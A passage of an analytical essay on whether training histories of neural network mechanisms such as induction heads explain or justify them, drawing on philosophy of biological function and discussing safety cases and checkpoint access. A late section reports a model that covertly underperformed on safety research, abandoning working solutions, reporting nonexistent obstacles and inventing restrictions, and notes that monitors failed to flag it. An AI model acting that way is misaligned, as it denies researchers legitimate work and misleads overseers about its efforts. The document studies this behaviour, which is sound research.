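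The ability does not always fade. In the 2023 experiments, a moderate penalty on large weights seemed to prevent fading, at least for as long as training ran. In the 2025 follow-up, the ability did not fade when one of the example images was identical to the image the model had to label, which makes lookup easier. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) found that the ability sometimes weakened without disappearing, and that in synthetic experiments it might not fade at all. In its theory, the outcome depends on how difficult lookup and memorising are.

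These results don't show that large language models lose the ability to do tasks demonstrated by examples. In the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt examined, accuracy on such tasks kept rising gradually through training.

### From pretraining to the deployed model

The model people use has usually been trained further after pretraining. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. There is little evidence on how this further training affects existing circuits. Xu, Yao and colleagues, and Yin and Steinhardt tracked attention heads only to the end of pretraining. Tigges and colleagues did not study fine-tuning either, though they suggest that changes during pretraining may help explain it.

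The closest evidence concerns continued pretraining on new facts. Kendiukhov describes research in which a model first forms a rough, unstable circuit for new knowledge. The circuit's layout then settles, and further training mostly refines the computations within it. Models learn new facts more efficiently when those facts relate to ones they have already learned. This suggests that later training builds on existing structure. But the research concerns circuits for new knowledge, so it does not establish that an old circuit, such as the one for induction, survives later training.

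The history may no longer fit the finished model. Induction heads form when copying is a reliable way to predict the next token, but later training may reward copying more, less or in different places. The heads might stay useful, lose their role or become part of another strategy, as they did in the labelling experiments.

Developers could investigate this with the same methods, by ablating the induction heads before and after fine-tuning and then putting the pretrained heads' weights back into the fine-tuned model. If the ablations had different effects but restoring the old weights changed nothing, the cause of the difference would probably be elsewhere in the network, as it was in the labelling model, where the first layer had changed.

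A developmental account therefore has to continue up to the checkpoint people use, and its description of present purpose has to be based on tests of that checkpoint.

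## Whether a history of formation gives a reason

Suppose a laboratory had a complete developmental account of the induction head in its deployed model, with a date, prerequisites, the training data behind it and a test of what the head does now. The last row of the design record, the justification, might still be empty. Someone who thinks that the history fills it could argue as follows:

1. A design record explains a part by what its designers chose it to do.
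2. Training retains structures because they lower the loss.
3. A developmental account documents which structures training retained and why.
4. A developmental account therefore supplies a rationale.

A training history can seem to be a substitute for a design record because "Why is this here?" can be a question about a cause or a reason, and in ordinary engineering the same note often gives both.

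### Causes and reasons

In a design rationale, a designer explains what a part is for but also claims that the choice was a good one, which other people can dispute. Suppose a programmer notes that a function uses a slow sorting method because its lists never have more than ten items. A colleague can check whether the lists stay that short, or accept that they do and object that the next version will need longer ones. The note may be an accurate history of what the programmer thought and still give a bad reason.

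Nobody can criticise a cause as a bad decision. If someone says a bridge cracked because water froze in a joint, an engineer can only question whether that explanation is true. The same applies to the claim that an attention head formed because copying lowered the loss on repetitive text.

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a thing's merit by its origin alone. A theorem that came to a mathematician in a dream still needs a proof, and once it has one, the dream doesn't count against it. But origins can be evidence. A thermometer from a reliable factory is probably accurate, so it makes sense to trust it until someone tests it. If it then reads 90 degrees Celsius in water boiling at sea level, that result outweighs the factory's reputation.

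### Purposes without a designer

The argument's best defence is that biologists say what organs are for without supposing that anyone designed them. They say the heart is for pumping blood, not for making a thumping noise, even though doctors find the noise useful.

In the 1970s, Larry Wright proposed a definition that separates a thing's function from its other effects. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump, since ancestors with pumping hearts survived to have descendants with hearts. Hearts also thump, but that isn't why they are there. Philosophers call this an etiological theory of function, meaning one based on causal history.

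The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists what philosophers usually expect from a theory of function. Such a theory should explain why a part exists, separate functions from lucky accidents (such as noses holding up glasses), and allow for malfunction. Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) puts most weight on malfunction. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, just as a broken can opener is still for opening cans. Millikan's "proper function" allows this because it depends on the past. Roughly, a thing has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that did a certain job, and exists because they did it.

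A common objection to defining function by history is that William Harvey knew what the heart does in the seventeenth century, long before the theory of natural selection. Millikan replies that her definition is like "water is H₂O", which defines water without describing how people recognise it. Karen Neander, who defends a similar theory, replies that hers analyses the concept of function that modern biologists use. Elhage and colleagues were in Harvey's position when they studied finished models to work out what induction heads do.

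Wright's definition fits the induction head well. The head causes copying, and it seems to exist because it copies. When Wang and Murfet stopped rewarding models for completing repeated sequences, induction heads almost entirely failed to form.

### Does training select anything?

Wright's definition is too broad, though. Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample in 1976, in which a scientist notices a gas leak in a hose but passes out from the gas before fixing it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, but releasing gas is not its function.

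Training produces similar cases. Many networks use neurons that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a neuron's input becomes negative on every training example, its gradient is zero too, and without weight decay its weights stop changing. The neuron then keeps outputting zero because its zero output prevents the weights from changing, even though this doesn't help the network predict anything.

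Millikan and Neander avoid such cases by requiring a history of selection. This requirement is a problem for the second premise, because natural selection works on a population whose members leave different numbers of offspring, while gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights.

Arthur (2026) argues in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that selection doesn't need a population. Suppose a lock has 23 letter wheels and opens on one phrase. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take about $10^{25}$ years to find the phrase. If each wheel stays put once it is right, the search takes about ten minutes, even if the wheels have to come right in a fixed order. The search involves only one lock, which has no offspring. Arthur's conditions are that a system's features vary, that some states last longer than others, and that a state lasts about as long as the ones just before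 it. Arthur thinks gradient descent meets these conditions because its steps get smaller near a good solution, so good states last longer.

Arthur concedes that the gradient steers the variation, which makes training more like selective breeding than natural selection, and offers the example mostly to stimulate ideas. A more serious problem for the second premise is that something can last longer without lowering the loss. The silent neuron lasts, and so does the first plateau of a deep linear network, where the loss is still high.

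Others look for the population inside the network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes the random starting weights as a large supply of variation in which gradient descent strengthens the patterns that reduce error and weakens the rest. Garson, in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, offers a test for whether these patterns count as a population.

Justin Garson's theory of function is meant to explain how brains acquire new functions within a lifetime, even though synapses, the connections between neurons, do not reproduce. On this theory, a part's function is whatever helped it last instead of others in the same population. The members of a population must affect one another's chances of lasting. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness is not their function, because one rock's survival usually makes no difference to another's.

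Garson's main example is a kitten with one eye covered from birth. Most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye. Depriving both eyes of sight doesn't cause the same loss of response, so disuse alone can't explain it. The synapses carrying signals from the open eye must be driving out the others.

Something similar may happen among induction heads. Any of the eight second-layer heads that Singh and colleagues studied could learn the task alone, but in the full model some ended up weaker than others. The weaker heads probably stayed weaker because the stronger ones had already removed most of the error that would have trained them.

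Garson measures a population's connectedness as the share of possible pairs whose members affect each other. Ten rocks in a pile have 18 touching pairs out of 45, or 0.4, which is below the 0.5 threshold Garson suggests as an illustration. With eight attention heads that add to the same output, the members of all 28 pairs plausibly affect each other, which gives a share of 1.

The comparison is imperfect because a losing synapse disappears, while a weak head stays in the network and may do something else. Garson also denies that strengthening a connection creates a new function when the connection has no competitors, and a gradient step on a single weight looks much like that kind of strengthening. The case for selection is therefore stronger for heads than for weights.

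Millikan also allows for functions that don't require competition. A thing can derive its function from the device that made it, if that device's own function is to get a job done by making such things. Engineers build training software to produce weights that predict well, so an induction head would inherit the function of helping to predict. Garson finds derived functions needlessly roundabout for brains, but they seem natural for networks. However, they make a part's function depend on the designers again, and that function is only as specific as the software's purpose.

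The second premise therefore needs qualification. Training retains some structures because they lower the loss, but it also retains by-products and vestiges, so researchers have to show which kind a given structure is.

This also makes the third premise more demanding. To document why training retained a structure, an account needs evidence that the structure is there because of what it does. Wang and Murfet's experiment provides such evidence, as does the experiment in which Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention. For most mechanisms in large models, researchers have only the date when a structure appeared or a graph in which a head and an ability appear together, and neither shows why training retained the structure.

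Biologists often have even less of a historical record than neural network researchers do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ron Amundson and George Lauder argue that palaeontologists can't use etiological functions because they usually can't find out what selection favoured in extinct animals. Neural network researchers can at least retrain a small network with something changed.

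### What an etiological function leaves out

Even if all three premises hold for the induction head, the conclusion is too strong. Garson says that functions are "normative" only in the sense that a part can have a function it is unable to perform, and that this has nothing to do with values. For example, some stretches of DNA copy themselves and insert the copies elsewhere in the genome. Garson suspects that these stretches can acquire functions, since they spread because they copy themselves well. Such a function explains why the DNA is there without showing that the animal is better off with it.

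An engineer can therefore use an induction head's etiological function to determine what the head is for, in the sense in which a heart is for pumping, and when it is broken. This doesn't settle whether the model ought to have an induction head.

In 1975, Robert Cummins proposed a different theory of function that doesn't depend on history. For Cummins, the function of a part is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. Pistons contribute to a car's capacity to carry people, and hearts to an animal's capacity to deliver oxygen. On this view, clouds have the function of making rain when we explain how the water cycle keeps soil moist, though we wouldn't call that their purpose.

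The two theories differ on whether a broken part keeps its function. Suppose an engineer compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely, and an induction head stops matching earlier tokens. On an etiological theory, the head still has the function of copying but fails to perform it, whereas on Cummins's theory it no longer has that function. The etiological description is more useful to an engineer looking for the fault, but an engineer who wants to know what the compressed model can do needs Cummins's.

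Research on finished networks mostly uses something like Cummins's notion of function. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the search for causal explanations of the model itself, and such explanations don't require a history. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) adds that the best way to divide a network into parts depends on what the researcher wants to explain. A part's Cummins function also depends on that choice. For example, an induction head contributes a lot to repeating a name but, in larger models, little to learning a task from examples.

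Some philosophers have tried to combine the two notions. Peter Godfrey-Smith resists this, remarking that unity is not always a good thing. A design record can include both, because it lists the source of a part and its present purpose in separate entries.

In 1963, the biologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about why an animal behaves as it does. The same questions apply to a learned mechanism.

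| Question | Birdsong | Induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: how does it work? | Hormones and brain areas that control singing | Matching a token to an earlier one and copying what followed |
| Development: how does it form? | A young bird learns from adults | Three subcircuits develop together |
| Selection history: what made it spread or last? | Singing helped ancestors breed | Copying lowered the loss on repetitive text |
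| Present use: what does it do for its owner now? | Attracts mates and warns off rivals | Improves predictions when text repeats, if tests of the current model confirm it |

In birds, development takes place within one life and selection over many generations. In a network, the same training steps account for both, so it is easy to mistake an explanation of one for an explanation of the other. The two can still occur separately in networks. Drawing random weights repeatedly and keeping the first set with a low loss would be a crude form of selection without any development.

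An engineer could answer all four questions about an induction head and still not know whether it should be in the product, because none of them is about whether the mechanism is acceptable.

### Two identical files

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into his exact double. He argued that this double, known as Swampman, could not mean anything by its words because it had never learned them. Millikan discusses a similar accidental double and accepts that its heart has no proper function, because it wasn't copied from any earlier heart.

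Suppose a laboratory trains a language model with three million weights and saves it in a file. Somewhere else, a random number generator happens to fill a file with exactly the same numbers. This is possible, though at 16 bits per weight the odds against it are about $10^{14{,}000{,}000}$ to one.

The two files give the same output for every input if the same software runs them. An induction head in one file is also an induction head in the other, with the same prefix-matching score, and removing it does the same damage. The history is therefore evidence about the mechanism but not part of how the mechanism operates.

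Some measurements that sound historical would also be the same for both files. The local learning coefficient depends on the weights and the data used to measure the loss, not on how the weights came about. An influence function calculated from the final weights would give the same scores for both files too. A high score for an XML file's influence on the induction head would also appear for the chance file, although no training text had any part in producing that file's weights. Such scores describe how the network would respond to a change in the data. Researchers need training records or retraining experiments before they can use these scores to claim where a mechanism came from.

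A safety assessor would lose almost nothing if the laboratory handed over the second file instead of the first, provided the assessor knew that the two were identical, which a computer can quickly check. Whatever the assessor can infer from the training history about the first file's behaviour applies equally to the second. Rejecting the second because of its origin would be the genetic fallacy.

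An assessor who has only the chance file is worse off. The assessor has no list of training texts to suggest which abilities to test or where someone might have planted a hidden behaviour, and no checkpoints to show which other mechanisms came close to forming. The assessor also learns nothing about the next model, because nobody can repeat an accident, while a laboratory can run its training process again with more data. Without a training history, there is less evidence about the file and less control over later versions, but the file still has everything it needs to work.

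On Millikan's theory, the chance file also lacks functions, so its induction head can't malfunction. An assessor has little reason to care about this, since a head that fails to copy a patient's name does the same harm whether or not the failure counts as a malfunction.

Millikan answers that such cases don't happen. Nothing as intricate as a living body has ever appeared by accident, so in practice intricate working parts are a sure sign of the right sort of history. Likewise, an assessor who finds a working induction head in a file of unknown origin can safely assume that someone trained the model, and the training data probably rewarded copying.

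### When developers aim at a mechanism

The argument so far has left out the developers' intentions. Developers choose the data and the loss function, and they can give reasons for these choices. *You Are What You Eat* compares them to chemical engineers, who control the ingredients and conditions of a reaction. Unlike chemical engineers, though, developers do not know in advance what the process will produce.

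Developers can have a reason for a network's ability but not for the mechanisms behind it. If they add program code to the training data so that the model can write programs, they have a reason for the data and the ability, but not for the induction heads that repetitive code helps to form, because they didn't have those in mind. Similarly, a dog breeder who selects for a keen sense of smell has a reason for that trait without having one for the cells in the dog's nose.

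Wang and Murfet went further and gave four times the usual weight to tokens that complete repeated sequences. A developer who did this to make a model copy reliably would have a full rationale for the circuit. Some of the resulting heads would be there because somebody wanted them, and a colleague could criticise the decision, perhaps because users complain that the model repeats itself.

*You Are What You Eat* calls for a science of such interventions, which it calls "patterning". Wang and Murfet took the term for their title. The paper describes interpretability as learning to read networks and patterning as learning to write them. According to the paper, most current methods for making models behave as intended change the data, which affects internal structure only indirectly.

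A sincere reason can therefore be wrong. One of Wang and Murfet's changes to the parentheses data produced the behaviour they wanted, but through a different mechanism from the one they had planned. *You Are What You Eat* also warns that, because of the trade-off between loss and complexity, developers may not get the intended solution even if their data make it the best one available.

A record of the developers' reasons therefore covers what they were trying to produce. They still need to check that the finished model contains the mechanism they intended. There is no such reason to record for mechanisms that nobody intended, currently nearly all of them.

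### Lower loss and the developer's requirement

Although developers choose the loss function, something that lowers the loss doesn't necessarily serve their purpose. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft letters that state each patient's current dose of a drug. In nine out of ten training letters, the dose after the second mention of the drug is the same as after the first. In the tenth, the doctor has changed it. Suppose also that without an induction head, the model gives the correct dose a probability of 0.10 in every case. With the head, the probability is 0.80 if the dose is unchanged and 0.02 if it has changed.

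| Model | Loss, dose unchanged | Loss, dose changed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the head | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| With the head | 0.22 | 3.91 | 0.59 |

The head reduces the average loss by about three quarters, so training would keep it, and "it lowered the loss" would correctly explain why it is there. But the hospital needs the model most for patients whose dose has changed, and for them the head makes the right answer five times less likely.

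Developers could reduce this problem by giving more weight to letters with changed doses. A lower loss would then be better evidence that the model meets the requirement. But the loss would still be an average over the training examples, so the head could lower it while doing harm in cases that are rare or missing from the data.

Inspecting the weights doesn't settle the matter either. Watanabe (2024) explains part of the reason in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*. In many classical statistical models, different parameters always give different predictions, so each parameter has a definite role. If a model predicts the price of a house as $a + b \times \text{size}$, then $b$ is the price of an extra square metre, and an engineer can check whether it is sensible. In a neural network, different parameters can give the same predictions.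 If a network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, the pairs 2 and 3, 1 and 6, and −2 and −3 all give the same result, so an engineer can't tell from $a$ alone what the network does.

Sumio Watanabe, whose theory underlies the local learning coefficient, concludes that "we cannot examine whether the model's learning is subject to the designer's intention" by checking the parameters of such a model. He adds that treating all settings that give the same predictions as a single setting doesn't make the parameters easier to understand, because the resulting space generally has infinitely many dimensions around a singular point.

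Watching the training process may not help much more. Watanabe points out that a sudden change during learning could be a fault or a Bayesian phase transition, which makes it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong.

Watanabe's remark is about parameters, and researchers can often avoid the difficulty by studying larger structures. For example, they recognise an induction head by what it attends to and copies, whichever of the many equivalent weight settings produces it. *You Are What You Eat* quotes the remark in support of studying internal structure, on the grounds that good test results don't reveal how a model will behave in new situations.

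Even a perfect understanding of a model's structure would not include the designer's intention, because the file doesn't contain it. Two laboratories could train identical models, one hoping for a model that copies doses and the other for one that notices when doses change. The same induction head would serve the first laboratory's purpose and work against the second's. To find out whether a mechanism serves a requirement, someone has to state the requirement and test the mechanism on the cases the requirement covers. An identical file produced by chance would do exactly as well in that test as the trained one.

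## Using training history in a safety case

Developers who must show that a system meets its requirements often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases are common in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and AI companies have started to adopt them. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new levels of capability bring new complexity and make aviation's rigour hard to match.

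A safety case breaks a broad claim, such as "the model is safe for drafting hospital letters", into narrower claims that evidence can support directly. A developmental account can't support the broad claim, because it doesn't contain the hospital's requirements, but it could help support some of the narrower ones.

### Claims that rest on training history

| Use | Claim | Evidence needed | What would defeat the claim |
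|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting a claim about a mechanism | The model fills in doses by copying, because copying was reliable in its training text | Retraining on less repetitive text, with random controls; ablation of the deployed model | Another mechanism fills in the doses, or later training changed what the copying heads do |
| Deciding when to reopen the case | The argument holds for the new version, because nothing the mechanism depends on has changed | Experiments showing which changes to data or training affect the mechanism | The mechanism changes although nothing on the list did |
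| Warning of unplanned structure | Any large change in structure during training would have triggered an investigation | A measure that detects known changes and has a known rate of misses | Someone finds a large change that the measure missed |

An assessor can use the first claim to see where a good test result might mislead, though the claim doesn't show that copying is safe. If the hospital tries the model on 1,000 ordinary letters, the dose will be unchanged in about 900 of them, and a model that copies will do well overall. An assessor who knows that training rewarded copying would ask for a separate test on letters in which the doctor changed the dose.

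For the second use, the trace links from a learned mechanism to the safety case would have to start from properties of the training data. According to Aoyama and colleagues' formula, if a tenth of the tokens offer an opportunity to copy, an induction head forms only if the earlier continuation recurs at least about 37% of the time. If developers filter out tables and program code and the recurrence rate falls from 50% to 30%, they should reopen every claim that relies on the induction head. The 37% threshold comes from small models trained on artificial text, so it may differ for their model.

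Compression belongs on the list too. *You Are What You Eat* warns that deleting weights or storing them less precisely tends to sacrifice performance for lower complexity, which could favour a simple shortcut over the intended solution. A change of random seed is harder to handle, because developers usually make one whenever they retrain a model. In the parentheses experiments, changing only the starting weights could change which rule a model followed, so a claim about that rule would lapse with every retraining. A claim that the model has a previous-token head would be safer, since every seed Trott examined produced one.

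In the third use, a jump in the local learning coefficient (LLC) gives developers a reason to investigate, but a flat curve is weak evidence that nothing happened, because a network can change while its LLC stays flat. Nobody has measured how often such tools miss a change in a large model.

### From millions of weights to trillions

Researchers have established causes mostly in small models. Chen, Luo and Pan confirmed their tracing of induction heads by retraining models with up to 160 million weights, but did not confirm it this way in the OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. Şahin and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights while withholding most of the reward for copying, so experiments on a general pattern in the data have reached a larger scale than those on individual samples. Some current models have a trillion weights or more, over 6,000 times as many as the largest model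 retrained to test individual samples.

The compute needed to train a model is roughly proportional to the number of weights it uses per token times the number of tokens. A proper control also requires several training runs. Wang and Murfet trained 16 models to compare four settings, which takes little compute with three million weights but is infeasible for a company's largest model.

Two shortcuts would reduce the compute needed for control runs. Researchers can stop a control run soon after the mechanism would normally have formed. Pythia 1B had formed its induction circuit by about 6 billion of its 300 billion training tokens, so a run that tests only whether the circuit forms would need about 2% of the full training. For a mechanism that forms late, researchers can start from a checkpoint saved just before the change and repeat only the next stretch of training with something altered.

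An experiment that starts from a checkpoint can test only causes that act after it. One that branched off at step 5,000 would miss the early harm that Lee and colleagues saw when they gave induction tokens extra weight in the first 500 steps.

### Checkpoints and who may see them

Storage is a smaller obstacle than computation. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at 16 bits per weight. Keeping 200 checkpoints, as many as Olsson and colleagues had for each small model, would take 400 terabytes, and several times that if the laboratory also keeps what it needs to resume training. A company that can train such a model can afford this much storage.

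Outside assessors also need permission to see the checkpoints. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four can receive checkpoints, source code, training data and technical documentation, depending on what each assessment needs. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training runs, and METR will look at OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

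Apollo will assess the claim that "Training did not incentivize subversion", where subversion means covertly working against the developers' intentions. It will get selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training, which are the closest thing here to a change log. Even if the claim is true, the model could still subvert its developers, because training also produces by-products that it never rewarded. Apollo will therefore also assess whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it while in use inside the company, and whether their reasoning would reveal it.

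The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to omit confidential information from its published reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how an omission affects its conclusions. Readers outside OpenAI may still have to accept a claim about training without seeing the history that supports it.

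### Following features across checkpoints

An assessor with access to checkpoints can't inspect thousands of heads and millions of neurons in each by hand. Sparse crosscoders automate part of the work. They look for features, patterns in a network's activations that go with a recognisable property of the text, such as a plural subject. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations of several checkpoints at once from a single list of features:

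$$\hat{x}^{(t)} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{(t)}$$

Here $\hat{x}^{(t)}$ is the reconstruction for checkpoint $t$, and $f_i$ is feature $i$'s activation on the current text, which all checkpoints share. The vector $d_i^{(t)}$ is the feature's direction in checkpoint $t$. If its length is near zero in early checkpoints and large in later ones, the feature probably formed in between. Researchers don't have to know in advance what they are looking for, as they do with the progress measures for grokking.

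*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge et al., 2026) used crosscoders to follow features through pretraining. Most features began to form around the same point in training, and more complex ones tended to appear later. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared three checkpoints at a time from openly available models. It also estimated how much each feature affected the model's performance on language tasks at each checkpoint, which showed when a feature started to matter as well as when it appeared.

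These tools fill in dates and some present purposes, but not causes, and the dates can be wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* discusses known problems with sparse autoencoders, the related tools for single checkpoints, such as features splitting into several or changing when the tool is retrained with another seed. If crosscoders share these problems, some features that seem new may be artefacts of the tool. Anyone who uses a crosscoder as a warning system would have to train several and check that their results match.

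### When the model produces its own training data

In pretraining, the text stays the same whatever the model does, so researchers can delete a sample, train again, and attribute the difference to that sample. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The updated model then produces the next batch of attempts. *You Are What You Eat* describes this as influence in both directions between the data and the model. If researchers delete one early attempt, the model will produce different attempts afterwards, so the two runs soon have different data throughout.

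It is easy to mistake an effect for a cause when searching a training history for the source of a behaviour. Suppose a model quietly withholds help in one attempt out of 1,000, and a flaw in the grader raises the odds of this behaviour by 10% in every round of training. After 10 rounds, it occurs in about 2.6 attempts per 1,000, and after 73 rounds in about half. By then, about four fifths of the attempts with the behaviour come from the last 20 rounds. A search for similar training examples would mostly turn up these late attempts, which the model produced because the flaw in the grader had already made the behaviour common.

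The theory behind the LLC also needs adapting, because its usual form assumes that examples are independent draws from a fixed source. Elliott and colleagues did part of this in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (January 2026) by replacing the loss with regret, which is how far the model's expected reward falls short of the best possible. They proved that the LLC then governs which policies (ways of choosing actions) the Bayesian posterior favours. The theory predicts moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

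They tested this by training an agent in a gridworld, a small artificial environment made of squares. The agent's policy developed in stages, and regret dropped sharply as the LLC rose. The LLC also registered transitions when they estimated it using only situations where the earlier and later policies had the same regret. This suggests that the measure can detect a change in how an agent chooses its actions before performance tests do, which would be useful in a warning system. But a gridworld agent is much simpler than a language model that writes code for hours, and nobody has shown that the result holds for such models.

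### A change with a date and no known cause

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about its model GPT-6 Astra. Some of its researchers had found that Astra made little progress on safety projects, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored essentially the same on both.

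OpenAI could tell when the change happened. The gap was almost zero at the start of reinforcement learning and grew to 6 percentage points during it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news account of the findings. Like the in-context learning score, the gap doesn't show which part of the network changed.

OpenAI suspected two parts of the training. In certain tests, one of the graders used in reinforcement learning gave covertly reduced help a higher score than an open refusal or a complete job. Fine-tuning on one dataset also made models more likely to invent restrictions and stop work on safety grounds. When OpenAI subtracted the weight changes associated with that dataset from the finished Astra model, the model did more of the safety work and the gap disappeared.

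Further experiments did not show that the dataset could explain the behaviour by itself, and OpenAI did not establish the exact cause. The subtraction was an experiment on a finished model, and if several parts of training had each made Astra more cautious, undoing any one of them might close the gap. A more direct test would be to repeat the relevant stretch of training without the dataset, and again with a different grader. The date doesn't establish the cause either, because reinforcement learning can amplify a tendency that came from elsewhere.

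OpenAI learned more about when the finished model underperforms. The gap was still 5 points after OpenAI excluded open refusals. It fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI also excluded every attempt in which Astra's written reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. The simplest hypothesis is that Astra is overcautious about work that looks risky. OpenAI found no evidence of a deliberate plan to obstruct safety research, though it could not rule out motives that Astra did not write down.

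The case also tests the idea of a warning system. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company counts misalignment flags from its monitors during reinforcement learning and uses the counts in deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run. But according to OpenAI's own summary, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the monitors raised no such flag in most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem. A low count would therefore have been poor evidence that nothing unplanned had formed. The matched tasks did reveal the problem, but OpenAI built them only after researchers complained.

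### How much understanding assurance needs

*You Are What You Eat*, by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, suggests that this is the expected result of training models without understanding how data shape them. It argues that neither tests nor a careful choice of data can give enough assurance for widely used general systems. In the earlier example, suppose that solution A is a shortcut that follows the developers' rules in most cases and solution B is the behaviour they want. The posterior would then give A more probability than B until there were about 9,100 examples, and training might also favour A if gradient descent has a similar bias.

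Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that trial and error has worked well so far, and reply with the history of steam engines. Engineers built the first ones largely by tinkering. As they pushed engines to higher pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led to government investigations in Britain and France, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The comparison makes it plausible that AI will need a theory when people use it in extreme conditions, but it can't show that a theory of learned structure can be developed in time. Lehalleur and colleagues concede that the understanding needed may be out of reach. Critics who expect that it is would work instead on policy and on safeguards around deployed models.

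Two large interpretability teams have adopted more modest goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could help solve directly. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic. That team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, which proved difficult. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

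This is good evidence that experienced researchers don't expect a complete account soon, but weaker evidence that one is impossible. Lindsey also cites urgency as a reason, since models have attacked real computer systems and do more of their reasoning without writing it down. One of the team's new priorities is to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. To do that, an investigator needs to trace the history of one behaviour, a much smaller task than explaining a whole network.

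Nick Cammarata of Goodfire is more optimistic about complete accounts, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, and that earlier networks seemed tangled partly because of fixable flaws in their architecture. If this is right, assessors could follow the same neurons from checkpoint to checkpoint without first training a crosscoder, and might be able to read what Astra computes when it withholds help. OpenAI would still have to retrain the model with either the grader or the dataset changed to find out which was responsible for that computation.
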